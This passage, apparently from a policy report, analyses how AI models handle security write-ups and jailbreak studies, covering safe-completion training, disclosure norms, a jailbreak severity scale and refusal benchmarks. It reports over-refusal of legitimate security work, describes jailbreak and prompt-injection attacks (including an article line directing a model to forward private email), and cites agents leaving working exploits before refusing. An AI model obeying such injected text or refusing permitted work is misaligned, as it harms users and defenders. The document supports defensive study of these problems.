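where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the policy, each between 0 and 1. The policy's main test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A user can also get credit-worthy help indirectly, for example through a good explanation of why the model declined.

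Suppose a user asks for a Brackenfile exploit. A complete exploit might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A test for the flaw with instructions for updating might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors this partial answer. But the formula doesn't make safety an absolute limit. An answer that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7, more than the fully safe partial answer. Which answer training favors therefore depends largely on how heavily the scoring system penalizes small safety violations.

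OpenAI tested the method in a controlled experiment with two otherwise identical models, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 real requests related to illicit behaviour. They could call the two answers equally helpful, so those percentages don't add up to 100.

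| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled experiment, which is the better evidence, shows a large gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety. The mistakes also became less serious, with a third fewer answers rated clearly unsafe. Automated grading on about 9,000 requests showed similar patterns, but also a slight loss of safety on openly malicious requests about illicit acts. The paper doesn't report cybersecurity separately, so we can't tell how well the method works for exploits.

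Similarly, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing, but steers its refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

This training doesn't help when a classifier blocks the request first. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, content filters and switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals.

### What a good partial answer contains

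The reader of a summary usually wants to make a decision, such as whether to install an update tonight. A good answer gives them what they need for it:

- **The finding**, in a sentence or two, with the CVE number.
- **Who is affected**, including the versions and any setting that matters.
- **The cause in general terms**, so that a developer can look for the same mistake elsewhere.
- **The severity**, and what an attacker could gain.
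- **Evidence of exploitation**, with a date, because this can change within hours.
- **Repair and detection**, checked against the maker's own notice where possible.
- **A pointer to the original.**
- **A plain statement of what the answer leaves out.**

Assistants should consider severity and evidence of exploitation separately. A flaw can have the maximum severity score before anyone has exploited it, and a less severe flaw may be more urgent if criminals are already using it. A high score is also no reason to refuse an explanation, because it describes the flaw, not how much the explanation would help an attacker.

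For Brackenfile, an invented summary might read:

> CVE-1900-20417 lets a stranger read files on a Brackenfile server without logging in. Your version, 6.1, has the flaw, and 6.3 fixes it. The cause is an older page that never checks whether the visitor has logged in. This is serious if the server holds confidential documents. The write-up includes no reports of real attacks, but it is six months old, so the maker's notice may have more recent news. I recommend installing 6.3, then searching your logs for visits to the older page by people who hadn't logged in. I left out the short proof of concept in the original Portuguese post because you don't need it for the update.

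Nothing in this summary would save a competent attacker any time, and an administrator could act on it immediately.

### Objections to partial answers

A vague answer can be worse than a refusal, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. If the summary had only advised the administrator to "follow security best practices", they might have thought the server was safe. OpenAI's helpfulness scale gives one point to a flat refusal and two to general safety advice that doesn't help with the task. Some of the measured improvement, especially on malicious requests, may therefore come from more polite refusals rather than useful partial answers.

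A partial answer can also reveal too much. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology requests and found nine that refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and gave partial help with at least 10%. That help ranged from a complete procedure with a disclaimer to harmless information about a related subject. A company that counts both as "partial" can't tell from the count whether the answers were safe, so someone has to read them.

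An assistant can solve much of the first problem by saying what its summary leaves out. When Anthropic apologised for its covert limits on AI research requests, it told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had hidden the limits partly because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses. That risk is real for some safeguards but hardly applies to a summary, because telling readers that a public post contains a proof of concept reveals only what they would see by opening it.

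Another objection is that a framework that rates each request alone can miss how small steps add up over a conversation. This danger is limited when the assistant only restates a single document, since even fifty answers about the Brackenfile write-up would together contain no more than the write-up does. The total grows when the assistant starts to fill gaps, fix code or combine sources. The assistant should therefore judge a new request by what the whole conversation would provide if it answered.

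Agents can take many steps in response to one request, so a refusal may come too late to prevent harm. In the study by Saebo and colleagues, Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before refusing. In 12 cases across two models, the agent left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files before refusing.

Some attackers will spread their questions over many conversations or accounts, where no single assistant can see the pattern. In November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a system for business customers that looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

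The hardest objection is that leaving out details the source already publishes may be pointless. A user who pasted in the proof of concept already has it, and one who supplied a link can open the page. There may still be good reasons to omit the code from a summary, but they mostly concern usefulness. A manager who asked for one page doesn't want the code, and the assistant might copy it incorrectly.

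Leaving out exploit details has more effect when the source is hard to find or has disappeared, or when the published code doesn't work and the assistant would have to repair it. Repeating one of the broken exploits from the React or PHP emergencies would have given an attacker almost nothing, but fixing it could have given them a working attack while most servers were still exposed. To limit harm, an assistant should therefore be more careful about adding missing details than about repeating published ones.

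## Are studies of jailbreaks a special case?

The detail that authors may withhold from a jailbreak study is often a prompt. To misuse a proof of concept for Brackenfile, someone must find a vulnerable server and run the code, but anyone can copy a working prompt into a chat window. Even so, most readers need only the findings, which an assistant can summarize without repeating a prompt.

### What the studies report

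Jailbreak researchers usually report which models they attacked, what kinds of forbidden request they tried, how often they got a harmful answer, and how much a proposed defence helped. Developers building products on those models want to know whether to add protections. Safety researchers compare attacks and defences across studies. Regulators need to judge how urgent a finding is, as US officials had to when they learned of Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June 2026. Reporters have to tell the public whether a dramatic claim matters.

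Success rates are easy to misread. Some researchers count every attempt separately, while others count a request as a success if any of several attempts worked. If a prompt works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. "Success" can also mean only that the model didn't refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier evaluations often overstated how well jailbreaks worked because they gave credit for useless answers. A good summary therefore gives the model versions, the number of attempts and the test for success along with the percentage.

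Researchers also report how hard an attack was to find. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. A universal jailbreak unlocks many kinds of forbidden answer, not just the answers to one or a few requests. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours. CNAS links this speed to an automated method that AISI had developed in February. The two results involve different models and methods, so they can't show which company's safeguards were stronger.

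### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak study sometimes covers the same model that a user asks to explain it. The assistant may lack information about whether its maker has fixed the weakness, because the study may be newer than its training. The user can also try the attack in the same conversation, although an attacker could just as easily work directly from the paper. If a company let its assistant explain attacks on rivals' models but not on its own, customers comparing the products would get a distorted picture, so the same rule should apply to both.

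Fixes for jailbreaks are less reliable than fixes for software. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. An update to Brackenfile can permanently add the missing login check, whereas a safety classifier is trained to recognise a type of request, and someone may later find wording that it misses. Anthropic's new classifier for the Amazon technique took about two and a half weeks to reach users and still missed a small fraction of attempts. The company also tries to catch attacks that get through, and has kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

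In one respect, though, a hosted model is easier to protect than other software, because the company can change it for everyone at once, whereas thousands of administrators must each install a software update. Publishing a jailbreak after the fix therefore needn't expose customers who are slow to update. Open-weight models don't have this advantage.

A prompt can also work on models it wasn't developed on. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attack text on open models and then tried it on commercial ones. It succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. In April 2025, CERT/CC warned of two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' products with almost the same wording.

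Software flaws can spread through a shared component too, but vendors can often look up which products contain it. With a jailbreak, nobody knows which models are affected until someone tests it on them. The results from 2023 also show how much models can differ, so a summary shouldn't suggest that an attack on one model will work on all of them.

### Who describes the weakness

An AI company has an interest in how people describe a jailbreak of its model. When the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the reported method "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws. CNAS reports that the government attributed its information to a "highly credible trusted partner".

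That first statement didn't mention that Fable had written exploit code in one case, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. The code probably made little difference, since other models could write it too, but anyone who relied on the first statement would have had an incomplete account.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Her outside opinion supports Anthropic's account, though Anthropic had shared the report with her.

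People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful answers on sensitive subjects from Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Anthropic also excludes leaked system prompts from its rating scheme, since it publishes them itself. Anthropic's definition is reasonable, but a company that chooses its own also influences how many jailbreaks it has to admit to.

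An assistant that summarizes such a dispute should say who made each claim. If Anthropic's assistant called the Amazon finding "narrow" without attribution, it would be presenting its maker's position as fact. A rival's assistant would be just as misleading if it said researchers had "jailbroken" Fable without mentioning what the model had produced.

### How researchers disclose jailbreaks

Researchers usually tell developers about a jailbreak before publishing it, as they do with software flaws. Because a prompt may work on several models, they often have to notify several companies. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic briefed competing developers before publishing a jailbreak that its own researchers had studied. Companies sometimes publicise their own weaknesses, then, even though they have an interest in playing them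 down.

Conference disclosure rules don't fit jailbreaks well. Even the IEEE Symposium's usual maximum delay of 90 days may end before a company has a complete fix. Researchers also present many jailbreak papers at machine-learning conferences, which have less experience with disclosure. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks authors what safeguards they have for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, but its checklist sets no waiting period.

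Companies also pay people to find jailbreaks. A safeguards report from Anthropic lists a bounty programme and rapid response alongside classifiers and access controls, so the company expects outsiders to find some of its mistakes. In a public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic paid $55,000 to four people or teams who got past experimental classifiers.

Bounties can also restrict what the public learns. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in July 2025 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards, participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. The agreement kept working attacks private, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of the results.

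Governments may take on a larger role. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards independently. CNAS would go further by having CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and authorize public disclosure. Testing across companies would help show how widely an attack works. Requiring authorization would depart further from software disclosure, where CERT/CC mediates but researchers normally decide whether to publish.

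### Should authors publish working prompts?

Supporters of full publication point out that other researchers can't easily check a success rate without the prompts. Developers of smaller models, whom the authors may not have notified, can also use the prompts to test their own safeguards. Zou and colleagues argued for releasing their work in full because the methods were simple and any determined team could eventually have found them. The dispute over Fable provides another argument, because Anthropic and the government publicly disagreed for more than two weeks about a finding that almost nobody else could examine.

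The argument for redaction is that a prompt takes almost no skill to use, and ordinary users can't install anything to protect other people from it. Authors can report the models, success rates and defences without printing an attack that still works. They can also shorten any harmful answers they obtained, which may concern weapons or drugs and so could be dangerous to readers with no interest in computers.

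Published prompts can circulate for a long time. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Those models are now obsolete, and most of the prompts came from online communities rather than academic papers. But the study is evidence that publicity doesn't necessarily make a prompt useless within days.

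The two positions conflict less if authors separate the method from the prompt. CNAS treats an openly published technique as less widespread than an openly published prompt, presumably because fewer people can turn a description into an attack. Authors could publish the method and results, give working prompts privately to developers and to researchers who want to check the study, and release the rest after the prompts stop working. Someone would still have to decide which researchers qualify. This approach also works poorly for open-weight models, because a prompt may keep working for as long as people use them.

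### Anthropic's severity scale

In mid-2026 Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates jailbreaks by four measures.

| Measure | What it rates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
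| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Already public |

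The scores add up to a provisional level: 0 (none), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0, however easy it is to use.

Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if an attacker could combine it with another unfixed weakness. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

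On this scale, the Amazon technique would probably be level 0, since weaker models could do the same work. If so, the government suspended foreigners' access to a model over a finding in the lowest category. But that conclusion depends on Anthropic's own comparison with other models and on a scale Anthropic drafted after the dispute began.

The discoverability score is also zero for a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, and rises to the maximum once the jailbreak is public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it lets a company report a lower severity while it keeps researchers quiet, even though attackers may have found the technique on their own.

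CNAS had proposed a similar set of measures a few days earlier: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or while an agent carries out a lengthy task. Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent. CNAS also wants government agencies, not the company, to make the assessment.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws. Like a CVSS score, a jailbreak score on its own doesn't show whether a reader is exposed. A level 3 jailbreak may require no action from a developer who doesn't use the affected model.

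### What the scale implies for summaries

Anthropic designed the scale to rate jailbreaks, not summaries, but it helps show what a summary could change. A jailbreak in a public study already has the full score for discoverability, so explaining the study can't raise that score. Explaining why the safeguards failed also doesn't usually make the attack more powerful or make it work on more tasks.

Even when a jailbreak study is already public, an assistant could make the jailbreak more serious by doing work that the study doesn't include. Turning a general description into a working prompt makes the attack easier to carry out, and adapting it to new kinds of request makes it broader.

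Publicity affects jailbreaks differently from the flaws they help someone find. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is already well known. But a well-known jailbreak can still unlock something dangerous that no other tool offers, and on this scale being well known makes it more severe. Publicity is therefore a good reason to explain a jailbreak study, but not a sufficient reason to supply a working prompt.

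### Documents that address the model

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a document for the model that reads it. A jailbreak study may contain similar text only because it quotes the prompts it tested. The assistant could wrongly obey that text, or wrongly refuse to discuss the study because it looks like an attack.

OpenAI tries to keep its models from obeying instructions in quoted text by ranking the sources of instructions. In the October 2025 Model Spec, the company's fundamental rules come first, followed by its other system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and guidelines that context can override. Quoted material has no authority by default. In one example, a user pastes an article and asks for a summary to send to colleagues, but the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email and forward private data.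 The model should write the summary, point out the strange instruction and leave the email alone unless the user confirms.

The article in that example isn't in quotation marks, so the model has to work out which words are the user's own. OpenAI admits that this can be extremely difficult and advises developers to label outside text clearly. A user can give a document some authority, for instance by asking a coding agent to follow a project's setup notes. But a user can't override the fundamental rules, so pasting a jailbreak prompt and asking the model to obey it shouldn't change what it is allowed to do. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version leaves the ranking fundamentally unchanged and adds manipulation by third parties to its main categories of risk.

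Unnecessary refusal is also a security problem. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology company WWT, relays reports of malware containing text meant to make AI systems refuse to analyse it. If quoted text has no authority to make a model act, it shouldn't make the model stop either. The assistant should tell the user about the text and continue the analysis. A separate classifier may still block the request.

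### Where summary ends

Suppose a public study describes an attack on five models, explains in general terms why it worked and prints only half of a prompt. A user without verified access might ask for several kinds of help.

| Request | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|
| "Which models failed, and how often?" | Full answer, with versions and dates |
| "Why did the safeguards miss it?" | The authors' explanation, in plain words |
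| "Would their defence suit our product?" | Full answer, including the defence's limits |
| "Write the missing half of the prompt." | No prompt; explain that the authors withheld it |
| "It has stopped working. Can you fix it?" | No repair; explain which versions the authors tested |
| "Make it work on another model." | No adaptation; suggest asking that model's maker about authorized testing |

An assistant that completes, repairs or adapts the attack is no longer just summarizing. The assistant may still go beyond the text to help with a defence, just as it can suggest how to detect an attack on Brackenfile when the write-up doesn't.

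A developer may have a good reason to want a working jailbreak prompt, because a safeguard is hard to trust until someone has attacked it. The researchers or the model's maker can supply the prompt after checking who is asking. An assistant usually can't verify that in a chat.

Requests to reproduce a study need particular care. Reproducing results is normal scientific work, and an assistant could safely recalculate a paper's percentages from published data. But repeating the experiment on a commercial model involves generating attacks and keeping those that succeed, so an agent would need permission from the company that runs the model.

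## How could an assistant's judgement be tested?

A company that has decided where its assistant should stop still needs to find out whether the assistant stops there. A useful test would measure four things:

- **Harmful help given**: how often the assistant supplies something it should withhold, such as a working exploit for Brackenfile when none is public.
- **Legitimate help refused**: how often it withholds something it should supply, such as a translation of the Portuguese write-up.
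- **Accuracy**: whether a summary or explanation is correct and includes what the reader needs.
- **Consistency**: whether a request gets the same treatment when the user rewords it, repeats it or asks it later in a conversation.

A bad assistant can do well on a test that leaves one of these out. If the test counts only harmful answers, an assistant can pass by refusing everything. It can also pass a test that counts only refusals of legitimate requests by answering everything. An assistant that always decides correctly which requests to answer could still wrongly tell an administrator that Brackenfile 6.1 is safe. OpenAI's completion rates for Daybreak measure how often a model helps with advanced requests, but not how often it refuses ordinary ones.

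### Tests of over-refusal

Early safety tests mostly counted harmful answers, so every refusal looked like a success. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, also counts wrongful refusals. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Many of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. For OR-Bench (2024), Justin Cui and colleagues used AI models to produce about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't.

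Meta applied the idea to security. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) defines the false refusal rate as the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses as unsafe. Its prompts, on subjects such as cyber defence, may look malicious but express no malicious intent. Meta used synthetic prompts, whereas Campbell and colleagues later used real requests from students.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that they get almost everything right on the older, general over-refusal tests, so the scores no longer distinguish between models. This is consistent with the complaints about Fable's classifiers, because Jordan recorded classifier blocks separately from refusals by the model.

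Even if a model refuses none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true refusal rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean about 12,000 refusals per million requests.

Tests also differ in how they score partial answers. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a partial refusal of a safe XSTest prompt as an error, but counts a safe partial answer on FalseReject, a successor to XSTest, as a success. An assistant that explained the Brackenfile flaw but left out the proof of concept might fail under the XSTest rule and pass under the FalseReject rule.

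*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public sets of requests for malicious code, used to test whether models refuse. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and their requests and labelling methods differ too much for a meaningful comparison of refusal rates. None includes a standard measure of agreement between the people or programs that labelled refusals.

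Young and Moody also warn against mixing requests to explain malicious software with requests to write it. In their unpublished test of 13 coding models, refusal rates for the two kinds of request differed by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A single refusal rate may not show this difference, so a test of the ladder needs a separate score for each rung.

A model can also refuse too much in one setting and too little in another. In the study by Saebo and colleagues, five of seven hosted models refused every risky request but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. By contrast, *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports that six of eight leading models never refused to look for vulnerabilities in real systems. The second result concerns agents acting on websites, so it is weak evidence about how models handle summaries.

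Wintermute et al. (2026) found a similar problem in biology. They paired 61 routine analyses, adapted from published papers, with 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine analyses and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous tasks. Many combinations refused routine analyses about as often as hazardous tasks, or more often. Filters that acted before the model started to reason caused most of the refusals.

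### 3R-Bench

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, tested how conversations affect refusals. Their benchmark, 3R-Bench, has 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. The team chose 300 candidates from 13,765 suitable posts and had three security experts review each one. They kept only requests on which all three agreed: 50 harmless, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk.

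The team sorted the answers of eight models into four groups: refusals, bounded answers (useful help that withholds the operational part), full answers, and blocks by the provider. Asked the 50 ambiguous questions directly, the models gave these 400 responses:

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 301 |
| Bounded answer | 76 |
| Blocked by the provider | 14 |
| Refused by the model | 9 |

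A test that counted only the models' own refusals would give a refusal rate of about 2%, although users got less than a full answer about 25% of the time. The models also varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 fully answering 47 of the 50 questions and GPT-5.6 Terra fully answering 25.

Yang and colleagues then put the same requests after different earlier conversations. Models helped with an identical request more often after some conversations and less often after others. Some conversations also reduced help with harmless requests. A score on isolated questions may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant will respond to an administrator who has been discussing Brackenfile with it for half an hour.

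The team required unanimous labels, which made the results easier to interpret but removed the requests on which experts disagree, where a company most needs guidance. All the questions are in English and come from a help forum, so they don't represent requests to translate or summarize a write-up. Yang and colleagues point out that the three equal groups also don't show how common each kind of request is in real use.

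### How accurately models read security reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral 350 real threat reports averaging about 3,000 words. The models had to extract facts such as the attackers' name, the start of their campaign and the CVEs they used. Precision was 0.76, so about a quarter of the extracted facts were wrong. Earlier studies had reported 0.83 to 0.89, but on single sentences or paragraphs. A full report often mentions other groups and attacks, which the models confused with its main subject. The models also answered repeated questions inconsistently and were overconfident.

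*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models with 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports. A model must choose every correct option and no wrong ones. Models answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly when they read the reports as images, and did 5 to 10 percentage points better with plain text. Random guessing would score about 1.7%. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that choosing from a list differs from real work, where nobody supplies the options.

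Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and a newer model did much better on a related task. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers judged 210 explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote about code. One rated 205 fully correct and the other 209. For a smaller open-weight model, they rated only 122 and 138 fully correct. All the explanations concerned the same 30 pieces of code, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 reads a long report. But it suggests that a defender who switches to a small open model after a refusal may get a less accurate answer.

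Two other tests require the model to write something closer to a summary. For *CTISum*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected 1,345 threat reports and asked for a general summary of about 200 words and a shorter account of how the attack worked. They scored the summaries mainly by how closely their wording matched a reference summary, which is a poor measure of accuracy. A summary that told the reader to install version 6.1 instead of 6.3 would still match almost all the reference wording, but it would leave the reader's server vulnerable.

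Experts don't fully agree on what makes a good summary either. When five of them rated 50 of the reference summaries from 1 to 5, their agreement was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.61 when the team merged the five ratings into three, so many of the disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Microsoft researchers Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what analysts need. In a pilot, a word-matching score favoured a sparse summary over a detailed one that analysts preferred. They instead gave models 412 published articles, asked for written accounts of the attackers and the root cause, and had an AI grader score each account from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy.

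| Model | Accuracy on the root cause | Accuracy on the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Models did better on causes, probably because an article usually explains how an attack worked but may only hint at who was responsible. In a separate task, one model presented the identifier for a version of code as the fingerprint of a malicious file. An analyst who searched a network for it would have wasted time.

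*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls this the most realistic evaluation it reviewed. It also notes that all the material comes from one organisation, which published only some of its experts' criteria.

The table compares what these tests supply and measure.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce | Counts refusals | Checks accuracy |
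|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberSecEval 2*, false-refusal part | A harmless request that looks malicious | An answer | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | A forum question | An answer | Yes | No |
| Saebo and colleagues | Code, with a description of the flaw for the later stages | An analysis, a proof of concept or an exploit | Yes | Yes |
| Mezzi and colleagues | A published threat report | A list of facts | No | Yes |
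| Deason and colleagues | A published threat report | Choices from a list | No | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | A published threat report | A summary | No | Partly |
| Chen and colleagues | A published article | A written account | No | Yes |

Only Peng, Chen and their colleagues supply a published document and ask for something like a summary, and neither of their tests counts refusals. Saebo and colleagues check both refusals and accuracy but don't test summaries. None of these tests can show how often a current assistant refuses to summarize a write-up, or how often its summary is correct when it agrees.

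### The base-rate sum

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate ones. If one in a thousand requests is malicious, a filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones would block about 53 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 49,950 |
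| Allowed | 50 | 949,050 |

Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are malicious. The same filter would look much better on a test with 1,000 requests of each kind, where it would block 950 malicious requests and only 50 legitimate ones. A balanced test can measure both error rates well, but it can't show what share of blocks would be correct in actual use.

The filter blocks about 53 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops, so it is worthwhile only if stopping a malicious request prevents more than 53 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. The next table applies the invented dollar values used earlier to weigh benefit against harm. Each row assumes that all million requests are of one kind.

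| Request | Loss per wrongful block | Harm prevented per malicious request stopped | Total loss | Total harm prevented | Use the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the cause | $10 | $10 | $499,500 | $9,500 | No |
| Supply a test for the flaw | $150 | $2,000 | $7.5 million | $1.9 million | No |
| Build an exploit when none is public | $200 | $50,000 | $10 million | $47.5 million | Yes |

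With the same error rates, the filter is wasteful for explanations but worthwhile for unpublished exploits. If one request in a hundred were malicious, the break-even ratio would fall from 53 to about 5. Cutting wrongful blocks from 5% to 0.5% would lower it by almost as much, and a company has more control over its error rate than over how many requests are malicious. Either way, the filter would still be wasteful for explanations, because in this example a malicious request for an explanation does no more harm than a wrongful block.

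The sum also assumes that everyone gives up after a block. If people get an answer by rephrasing the request or switching models, the block prevents less harm from attackers, and honest users lose less.

### A better test

Researchers could combine parts of the existing tests to test how assistants handle published research. They might start with 40 real documents, including advisories, write-ups with and without a proof of concept, malware analyses, threat reports, academic papers and jailbreak studies. Some should be a few days old and others ten years old. Some should be in languages other than English, to show how refusals affect people who need a translation. A few should contain text addressed to AI models, or mistakes like the inadequate setting recommended in the PHP write-ups.

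For each document, the team would write one request for every rung of the ladder. In some versions the user would paste the text, and in others supply only a link, since OpenAI's rules treat these differently. Requests on the eighth rung would use an isolated practice system. The team would word each request three ways and run each wording three times in a new conversation and three times in a continuing one. The 40 documents would produce 5,760 answers per model.

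A panel of three defenders and three attack specialists would decide the right response to each request before seeing any answers. Attack specialists can judge how much work remains between an explanation and an exploit, and defenders know what an administrator needs to act. Each member would independently choose a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. At five minutes per request, the six experts would need about 160 hours between them to judge 320 requests.

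The team should publish the votes and keep the requests on which the panel disagreed. If the panel splits evenly between a full and a partial answer, the team shouldn't count either as an error. It can still measure consistency on these requests, because an assistant that answers one wording of a request and refuses another is deciding arbitrarily. If defenders and attack specialists regularly vote differently, companies should know, since their own rules may depend on whom they consulted.

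To measure accuracy, the panel would list the facts a reader needs from each document, such as the affected versions, the fix and whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Graders would mark each fact as right, wrong or missing, and separately count mistakes that could leave a vulnerable system exposed. They would also record anything the assistant added, because it may be false or may reveal a detail the researcher withheld.

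The test also needs a comparison group of people who use only a search engine, the baseline that Linder and colleagues suggest for technically simple answers. Researchers could give administrators and students the same document, randomly assign them to use an assistant or a search engine, and ask them whether a practice server is vulnerable and how to fix it. They could then compare the groups' speed and correctness to measure how much the assistant helps legitimate users. They would have to turn off the AI-written answers that many search engines now show above their results.

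Measuring how much an explanation helps attackers is harder, because few people can build an exploit within the time a study allows. The experiment by Saebo and colleagues with finished proofs of concept suggests an easier method. Researchers could give AI agents either the original document alone or the document with an assistant's explanation, then count the exploits that work on isolated systems. If the explanation made no difference, that would be direct evidence that it adds little for an attacker who uses an agent. It would be weaker evidence about human beginners, who might need the explanation more.

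### Automated graders

Reading 5,760 answers for every model would take too long, so researchers usually have a program do most of the grading. Searching for typical refusal phrases is easy but unreliable, as Campbell and colleagues found when they checked their program against human judgements.

An AI model can do better. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), GPT-5 judged whether 4,560 explanations of code gave the right reason for a vulnerability. Measured against experts' judgements, it misjudged 9% of the wrong explanations and 1.5% of the right ones. If an assistant wrote 1,000 explanations and 900 were right, a grader with these error rates would accept nine of the wrong ones and reject about 14 of the right ones. It would estimate that 89.6% were right, close to the true 90%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But one of the nine wrong explanations it accepted might concern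 a flaw that someone is about to patch.

Chen and colleagues report over 95% agreement between their AI grader and human experts. They reached this level by revising the grader's instructions over two rounds, using experts' comments on about 100 articles. A grader can do worse on new material than on the examples used to adjust it, so the graders in the proposed test should be checked on fresh answers.

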